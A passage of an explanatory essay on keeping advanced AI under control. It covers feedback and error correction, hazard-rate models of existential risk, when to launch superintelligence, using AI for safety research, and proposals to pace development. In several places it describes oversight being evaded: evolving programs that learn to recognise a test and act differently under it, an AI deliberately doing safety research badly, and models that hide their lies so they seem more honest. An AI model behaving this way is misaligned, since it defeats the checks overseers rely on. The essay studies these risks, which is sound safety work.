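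In a later discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Landry appealed to a theorem that no program can determine, even approximately, whether an arbitrary program has a given property. This resembles Rice's theorem, which covers all possible programs. But a designer can choose a program that is easy to check, such as the formally verified kernel seL4, and reject any program that the checker can't decide.

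Landry adds that the theorem holds "in relevant time intervals", but a time limit makes the question easier. A checker that knows a program's inputs can find out whether the program will delete a file in its next million steps by running an isolated copy for that long. The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows in advance what a learning AI will encounter in the world.

### Control without complete prediction

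A thermostat can keep a room warm without predicting the weather or who will open a window. In the simplest form of feedback, the heating increases in proportion to how far the room is below its target temperature. A cold spell that would have cooled the room by d degrees then cools it by d/(1 + g), where g is the strength of the response. If g is 9, a 10-degree drop is reduced to 1 degree.

In Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (2025), Anders Sandberg distinguishes between predicting a system and relying on it. He says people can rely on a system without knowing exactly what it will do, as a child relies on a good parent.

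Feedback can correct only what somebody measures. A faulty boiler can fill a house with carbon monoxide while its thermostat keeps the temperature at 20°C. A carbon monoxide alarm solves this problem, but only because people discovered that the gas was dangerous and knew to measure it.

Chaos doesn't rule out control through feedback either. Petillo contrasts a gas, whose pressure is predictable because its molecules' movements average out, with three bodies in space, whose paths become unpredictable because small errors grow. The James Webb Space Telescope, pulled by both the Sun and the Earth, has an unstable orbit in which small errors also grow. Its operators fire its thrusters every few weeks to stop it drifting away, and they don't need to know where it would otherwise be in ten years.

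A world economy is much harder to control than a telescope. Petillo's *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian* argues that a self-sufficient AI could influence its surroundings only gently, and that stronger interventions would have larger unintended consequences.

The immune system is a closer comparison. It produces cells with hugely varied, largely random receptors, and the cells whose receptors fit an invader multiply. Petillo notes that it also suppresses most cells that become cancerous, but that some escape and kill the host.

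Control can improve greatly as a system grows. Elephants have about 100 times as many cells as people, and would get far more cancer than people if risk rose in proportion to the number of cells. But Lisa Abegglen and colleagues (2015) estimated that about 5 per cent of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 per cent of people. Elephants have about 20 copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, while people have one. Later comparisons suggest that larger species get somewhat more cancer, but much less than their extra cells would imply.

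Elephants that died young of cancer left fewer calves, so evolution favoured better defences. Ellen argues that selection would not favour an AI's protections for people in the same way, because harming people need not harm the AI. Parts of the AI with weaker protections might even multiply faster. This is a serious objection to the comparison with elephants, but it is weaker while AI depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs, because people can stop supporting versions that harm them.

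### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann proved in 1956 that engineers can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Suppose three parts do the same calculation and the machine uses the majority answer. If each part independently fails with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. If each part fails 1 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time.

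The part that counts the votes can also fail, so von Neumann's design carried each signal on a large bundle of lines and repeatedly restored the majority. For parts that fail 0.5 per cent of the time, he calculated that a bundle of 5,000 lines would malfunction about four times in a million, and one of 10,000 lines less than once in a billion. The method works only if the parts' own failure rate is low enough, which in his design meant below about 1 per cent.

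It also requires failures to be largely independent. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had a backup guidance computer that ran the same software as the main one. Both failed when a number became too large for the software to handle, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

The same weakness affects a proposal Dakara made in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. Dakara imagines an AI made of 100 copies, in which one copy learns something new and the other 99 must approve what it proposes. If each of the 99 has an independent 10 per cent chance of approving a harmful change, the chance that all of them approve it is one in 10⁹⁹. But if a shared blind spot misleads them all 1 per cent of the time, the chance is about 1 per cent, and adding more copies would barely reduce it.

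Ellen accepts that error correction works well for stored data and for aircraft, whose software isn't constantly changing, but doubts that it works for an entire economy of learning machines. A majority vote only restores the signal the parts were supposed to carry, so it can't show whether the original instruction was good.

### Staying within what one can correct

An AI could also avoid actions whose effects it might be unable to correct. One commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* points out that a system can take on tasks easier than the hardest it can handle and use the spare resources for backups. Penalties for side effects are one way to encourage this caution. Dakara suggests that an AI could help people for 20 years and then shut itself down.

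Petillo replied with the formula y = xᵃ − xᵇ, where x is the AI's capability and y is its effect on the world, positive when good. The exponent a describes how fast the power to control grows, and b how fast the amount that needs controlling grows. The formula has the same form as the earlier model of solving and arrival rates. If b is larger than a, y is positive only while x is below 1. Petillo thinks an AI that weak could not prevent disaster, for example by stopping others from building more dangerous systems.

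But the limit is 1 only because the formula has no constants. If there is 100 times as much control as needed when x is 1, and b exceeds a by 0.5, the limit is 10,000. So an AI could be very useful before it reached the limit, even if the amount that needs controlling grows faster than control does. Someone would still have to estimate where the limit was and stop in time, possibly while competitors kept going. AlphaFold shows that an AI can do valuable work by making predictions, without running factories or copying itself.

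### Do uncorrected effects build up?

The argument depends on whether the effects that an AI fails to correct accumulate in a harmful direction. If they are small and mostly cancel out, the first two steps can be true without leading to disaster.

In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight because bolts were missing. A participant in the discussion of Petillo's essay uses this case to show how small mistakes can combine despite many layers of control. But nobody died, and regulators grounded similar aircraft. Airlines then inspected other planes and tightened the loose bolts they found, which made a repetition less likely.

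Selection could make effects accumulate even when people keep correcting them. Ellen argues that error correction removes the harmful variants it can detect and leaves the undetectable ones to multiply. Something like this happened in a computer experiment described by Joel Lehman and colleagues (2020). The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutated program in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its ancestor.

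Programs soon evolved that did not copy themselves when they received the test's unusual inputs, so they passed. Ofria then made the inputs look normal, but new programs evolved that copied themselves faster only some of the time, and some of these passed by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking how fast each line of descent copied itself during normal runs and removing any that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

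The experiment supports Ellen's claim that selection can exploit the gaps in a test, but also shows that a better test can close them. Ofria had the advantage of standing outside the system and knowing exactly which trait to measure. Damage to an ecosystem is much harder to measure than copying speed.

A simple calculation shows what step 5 requires. Suppose one part in 1,000 has a harmful change that the usual monitor misses, and these parts multiply 5 per cent faster per generation than the rest. They make up half of the population after about 142 generations. If a different kind of inspection takes place every 50 generations, the harmful parts become about 11.5 times as common relative to the rest between inspections. If each inspection removes 95 per cent of them, they become 43 per cent rarer each cycle and eventually die out. If it removes only 90 per cent, they become 15 per cent more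 common each cycle and eventually take over.

Step 5 therefore amounts to a claim that some harmful changes will always spread faster than any inspection can remove them. General limits on prediction can't establish this, because whether it is true depends on the rates of spread and removal.

Researchers could look for evidence by running large populations of agents that learn and copy themselves, and recording which changes spread and how long monitors take to find them. Undetected changes might mostly favour growth, as the argument predicts, or have no consistent direction. If larger populations had more undetected harmful changes per agent, even with monitoring increased in proportion, that would support Landry and Ellen. In the 2026 experiments on cheating, bad behaviour spread between agents, but all the agents in the large networks followed the rules on the next problem. This is only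 weak evidence against accumulation, because those agents didn't copy themselves or build their own hardware.

*Designing for Perpetual Control* argues that the longer people want an AI to stay safe, the more the task resembles controlling it forever. If the yearly risk of disaster stays constant, however small, disaster eventually becomes almost certain. But if the risk starts at one in 1,000 and halves every ten years, the total chance of disaster over all future time is only about 1.5 per cent.

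### A guarantee and a bound

Chaos and the theorems of Turing and Rice rule out a general guarantee that an AI will foresee every harmful effect of its actions. Ashby's law implies that even an AI that recognises a disturbance may lack a suitable response. Nobody can therefore guarantee that a capable AI will solve each problem it causes before serious damage occurs. These limits are compatible with Deutsch's optimism, which does not specify how soon problems will be solved.

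These results don't show that harm must exceed any particular level. The keeper who opens both gates for every storm can't say where the water will end, but he can promise that storms of up to 7 centimetres won't flood the houses. An 8-centimetre storm would exceed that limit, so he still needs to find out how large storms can get.

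## Irreversible harm and the order in which capabilities arrive

An 8-centimetre storm would flood the houses below the reservoir, but their owners could dry them out and repair them. If the dam burst and killed everyone in the town, nobody would be left to repair anything. Averages are a poor guide to a danger like that. Suppose an AI system halves the harm from all the town's ordinary problems but adds a 1 per cent chance each year that the dam bursts. The town would be much better off in a typical year, so a council that looked only at typical years would keep the system, even though the town would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century.

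### Hazard and survival

The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period if it hasn't happened already. If it stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving t years is 0.99^t, which falls to 13 per cent after two centuries. Halving the hazard rate only about doubles the time it takes for the chance of survival to fall that far.

If the hazard starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the yearly risks are 0.01, 0.009, 0.0081 and so on, which add up to only 0.1. The chance of survival is roughly e^(−X), where X is the sum of the yearly risks, so in this case it is about 90 per cent, however far ahead the council looks.

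A falling hazard doesn't guarantee that the town will survive for ever. If the hazard is 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, the sum grows without limit and catastrophe is certain in the end. But the sum grows so slowly that the town would have an 87 per cent chance of lasting a million years. Surviving for ever is therefore a stricter test than most planners need, and the size of the hazard over the next century or two may matter more to them.

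### Growth that raises risk and later lowers it

Several economists have asked whether growth makes this sum larger or smaller. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner (2019) modelled existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss, with the formula δ = δ̄C^εH^(−β). Here δ is the hazard rate, δ̄ is a constant, C is the world's total consumption and H is its total safety effort, from laboratory precautions to arms treaties. If C and H grow at the same pace, the hazard rate falls when β > ε and rises when β < ε.

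In Aschenbrenner's numerical example, ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so doubling both consumption and safety effort raises the hazard by about 7 per cent. People would have to increase safety effort about 2.5-fold to keep the hazard constant while consumption doubles. They may be willing to do so because, as they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and staying alive becomes more valuable relative to anything else they could buy. They then shift workers and researchers into safety, and the hazard rises for a time before it falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

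The hazard keeps rising even when nearly everyone works on safety if (ε − β)/β is greater than a measure of the returns to research. In Aschenbrenner's example the ratio is about 0.33, below the range of 0.5 to 2 that he cites for that measure. He thought the sparse evidence pointed to ε being larger than β, and he found it "surprisingly possible" that the hazard would keep rising despite safety work.

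A later version with the economist Philip Trammell, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), uses a simpler formula for the hazard, δ = δ̄A^αx^β. Here A is the most that people could consume with their current technology, and x is the share they do consume, giving up the rest for safety. The table shows what happens when technology doubles, using the paper's illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 2.

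| Share consumed | Consumption | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 2 | × 2 |
| 71% | × 1.41 | × 1 |
| 50% | × 1 | × 0.5 |

If β is larger than α, people can use new technology to reduce the hazard without cutting consumption. Otherwise, they can avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall towards zero.

Whether people choose enough safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the model, they have a chance of surviving for ever only if γ is above 1, and most of the studies that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite suggest that it is. Their simulation uses a γ of 1.5 and a hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year today. The hazard rises for another 25 years or so and then declines, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip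 ten dangerous years.

This argument for speed assumes that safety measures speed up along with other technology. Suppose instead that the annual risk of catastrophe is A/(1 + t)² per cent, where A is the level of technology, t is the number of years from now, and (1 + t)² represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the risk over all time is about 2 per cent, but if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the general form of this counterexample themselves. They also note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach differential technological development.

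Their model also assumes that governments make the best trade-off between safety and consumption, and they cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that real governments spend far too little on safety. The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to the earlier model. According to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he argued that the worst risks come from technology, not consumption, so richer people could not reduce them just by consuming less. The 2024 formula partly addresses this objection because its hazard rises with technology. But it still assumes that giving up consumption increases safety, which may not be true of every dangerous invention.

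### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should run a dangerous AI that makes them richer. He supposes that the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction in each year it runs. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a person's yearly consumption. The expected loss of life from one more year of AI is therefore equivalent to 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain.

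People should stop using the AI once they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If γ is 1, they reach that point after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold, and the chance of extinction by then is one in three. If γ is 2, they reach it after about four and a half years, when consumption has grown by 57 per cent, and the chance of extinction by then is 4 per cent. If the AI's yearly risk of extinction is 2 per cent, people should never use it for either value of γ, because the expected loss is 12 per cent from the start.

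These answers change if AI also cures diseases. People would then be risking their lives for longer lives as well as more goods, and Jones finds that much larger risks can become acceptable.

Stopping looks better in Jones's model than in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, mainly because switching off the AI in his model ends the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that dangerous technology already exists, so a world that stops advancing stays at its current level of danger forever. A 2025 revision of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

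### Risks that last and risks of a single step

Bostrom distinguishes between state risks, which build up for as long as a situation lasts, and step risks, which come from making a particular change. Nuclear weapons pose a state risk because they are dangerous for as long as countries keep them ready to fire. Switching on the first superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, might pose mainly a step risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step risks transition risks.

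Hurrying reduces state risk but not necessarily step risk. Suppose the world must get through ten dangerous steps to reach safety and faces a state risk of 0.2 per cent a year until it does.

| Pace | Years taken | Risk of each step | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 1% | 26% |
| Fast | 20 | 1% | 13% |
| Fast, with less care | 20 | 3% | 29% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an exponent, ζ, to represent how strongly the hazard responds to the speed of development. If ζ is 1, each step is equally risky at any speed, and only stopping avoids the risk. If ζ is above 1, faster development makes each step riskier. People can change this by taking more precautions. Nobody knows the value of ζ for AI.

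In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary household materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide.

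Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless countries become much better at preventing dangerous acts and at cooperating. A defender can lose to everyday attacks many times and recover, but protection against a black ball must be in place before the invention spreads. He considers very intrusive surveillance as one form of protection, though it could make a tyranny almost impossible to remove. We can't infer how likely a black ball is from the fact that people have drawn none so far, because no one would be here to count if they had.

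### When to launch a superintelligence

Bostrom has also considered the danger of waiting too long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an AI that did what people wanted could prevent most of those deaths.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. At a 97 per cent risk, for example, the average is 42 years.

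Bostrom doesn't recommend launching on those terms. His later models include the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is longest when that research moves at a moderate pace, since a short wait is enough if it is very fast and waiting achieves little if it is very slow. Even the longest delays are mostly under ten years. Under many assumptions, he favours moving quickly to a highly capable AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

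The result depends heavily on which deaths are counted against waiting. Bostrom cites a rule from earlier work by Binder that people should wait until safety improves no faster than the background risk builds up. Suppose a launch today has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and research cuts that chance by a tenth each year. The table applies the rule to three background risks, counting only the chance of reaching a successful launch.

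| Background risk counted | Yearly rate | Launch once the risk is below | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 1% | 22 years |
| Deaths of people now alive, at today's rate | 0.75% | 7% | 4 years |
| Constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average | 2.5% | 20% | None |

Someone who cares mainly about future generations would use the first row, and someone who counts only people alive today would use one of the others. The last two rows differ because assuming a constant death rate overstates how many people will die in the next few years, so part of the case for haste comes from that simplification.

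Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, which were central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. Haggstrom also argues that most people would refuse such a gamble if asked, and that builders of superintelligence should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he set aside the aim of minimising existential risk and that a full judgement would have to include other factors.

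Surgery is also a misleading comparison in one respect, because the patient has only two options. People could use narrower AI systems to develop treatments while putting off building superintelligence. If those treatments worked, fewer people would die during the wait, and a longer delay would become worthwhile.

### Leaving problems to a later AI

Waiting for better tools can be sensible. Suppose ten researchers would need 20 years to solve a problem, and an AI that arrives in five years could solve it in a month. Waiting gives the answer about 15 years sooner and frees the researchers for other work. But if the problem will do irreversible harm in three years, the AI arrives too late, and the only hope is to put far more people on the problem now.

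*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, criticises the view that people need only solve alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) and can leave everything else to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. During that time, new weapons could arrive before people have AI they can trust to help counter them.

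Some solutions are also available only early. While nobody knows which country or company will build the strongest AI, each has a reason to accept limits on whoever does. Once one of them is far ahead, it has much less reason to share power, and a more capable AI can't restore the uncertainty that made the agreement attractive. Slow institutions such as courts and parliaments need reform before the rapid changes begin.

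To show how hard decisions would become, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The United States drops an atomic bomb three months after starting to develop it, and the Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. AI advisers might help leaders think faster, but people would still need time to understand the advice and agree on it.

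These are reasons to prepare, not to try to solve everything now. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use advanced AI, which would make it easier to leave some problems until later. They also suggest building negotiation and forecasting tools before the rapid changes begin, and starting work on laws for questions such as the rights of digital beings. It makes more sense to postpone a question if people can easily revise the answer than if a single decision could settle it permanently.

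### Using AI to make AI safe

Alignment is the hardest problem to leave to a later AI because people need part of the solution before they can trust the AI's help, as with Good's docile machine. In *AI for AI Safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that this difficulty may be manageable because AI becomes useful before it becomes uncontrollable. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can greatly speed up safety work but are still too weak to overpower people who take precautions.

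Besides alignment research, Carlsmith thinks AI could help people measure risks and restrain the development of dangerous systems, for example by checking that companies keep to an agreement. The aim is for AI to improve safety faster than it improves AI capabilities. He says this could fail if people can't judge the quality of AI's safety research, if the AI deliberately does that research badly, or if the period in which it can help safely is too short.

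Whether this works depends partly on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, found little data on the question. They suspect that safety research is harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure. Researchers can test whether a model writes faster code by timing the code, but they can't test whether it has become more honest just by counting the lies they catch, because a model that has learned to hide its lies better will also seem to have improved.

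Automating research could also make oversight easier. AI systems that do research leave detailed logs, and people can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. If AI takes over routine work, people have more time to check results. But companies could use that time to build stronger models instead, and faster research produces more results to check.

Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies compare the productivity gains of their safety teams with those of other teams. Staff surveys would be an easy way to start, though workers can misjudge how much AI helps them. Trials that randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI would give better evidence but take more effort. Cunningham and colleagues model only AI's effect on capability research, so their estimates can't show whether safety or capability research gains more.

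Even if AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, safety research might still finish too late. Suppose safety research needs ten years at today's speed and a dangerous capability needs eight. If AI makes both five times faster, safety research takes two years and the capability arrives after 1.6. The gap shrinks from two years to less than five months, but the capability still arrives first. For safety research to finish first, AI would have to speed it up by more than 1.25 times as much as capability research.

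### Pacing AI development

In 2026, several proposals tried to change this order by slowing capability research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes four options from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

- Companies could temporarily stop improving their strongest models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Rules could reserve at least 70 per cent of computing power for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for capability research.
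- Companies could do their AI research only with models that are at least nine months old.
- Outside assessors could enforce a limit on each company's existential risk, for example 1 per cent a month.

One per cent a month is still a high risk. A company at that limit would have about an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. With three such companies and independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that year would be about 30 per cent.

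A pause helps only if safety improves during it. The pause stops the step risk of building stronger models, but the state risk from existing ones continues. If a company uses all its computing power for customers, it does no safety research of its own, and the pause improves safety only if others use the time well. According to Gan, Amodei argues that slower progress could give researchers an extra year or two for alignment and testing.

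Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated how much safety research such a plan would need. His scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at nearly every mental task. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. He allows 12 months of delay because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

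Safety research must make the final model's hazard about 57 times smaller, which is almost six halvings, to keep it below the limit of close to 1 per cent a month. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, the work needs at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is half as productive, it needs about 34 months, and no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

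Gan proposes that the company do only safety research at first and then develop its models at the original pace. Computing power quadruples in a year in his scenario, so a company that starts a year late can match that pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for the company to keep both promises this way, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose all the value of AI services in the first two years and 13 per cent of their value over five years.

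These results depend on figures nobody has measured. The 75 per cent risk and the assumed productivity of safety research come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan notes Amodei's view that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but a regulator can't calculate a number of months from that.

Growth in computing power can also undo part of a pause. In Gan's scenario, four times as much computing power doubles the speed of research. If a company pauses capability research for a year and then returns to its old division of computing power, it will do that research about twice as fast as before the pause. The rules would therefore also have to limit the pace of research after the pause.

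Rules on how data centres are used are much easier to enforce than a limit on risk. Inspectors can find large data centres and may be able to check what they are used for, although a company might label capability research as safety research. To enforce a risk limit, assessors have to estimate the monthly chance of an event that has never happened. Their estimates might differ by a factor of ten, and the company would have reason to prefer the lower one.

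A further objection concerns rivals, which Gan represents only by a deadline, without modelling how they would respond. If the leading company pauses and a less careful one overtakes it, the world may face the same step with less protection. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the balance between speed and safety depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on technology. A pause covering every leading developer would reduce this danger, but would need agreement between companies and countries that don't trust one another. It would also delay medical and other benefits, which is why Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.
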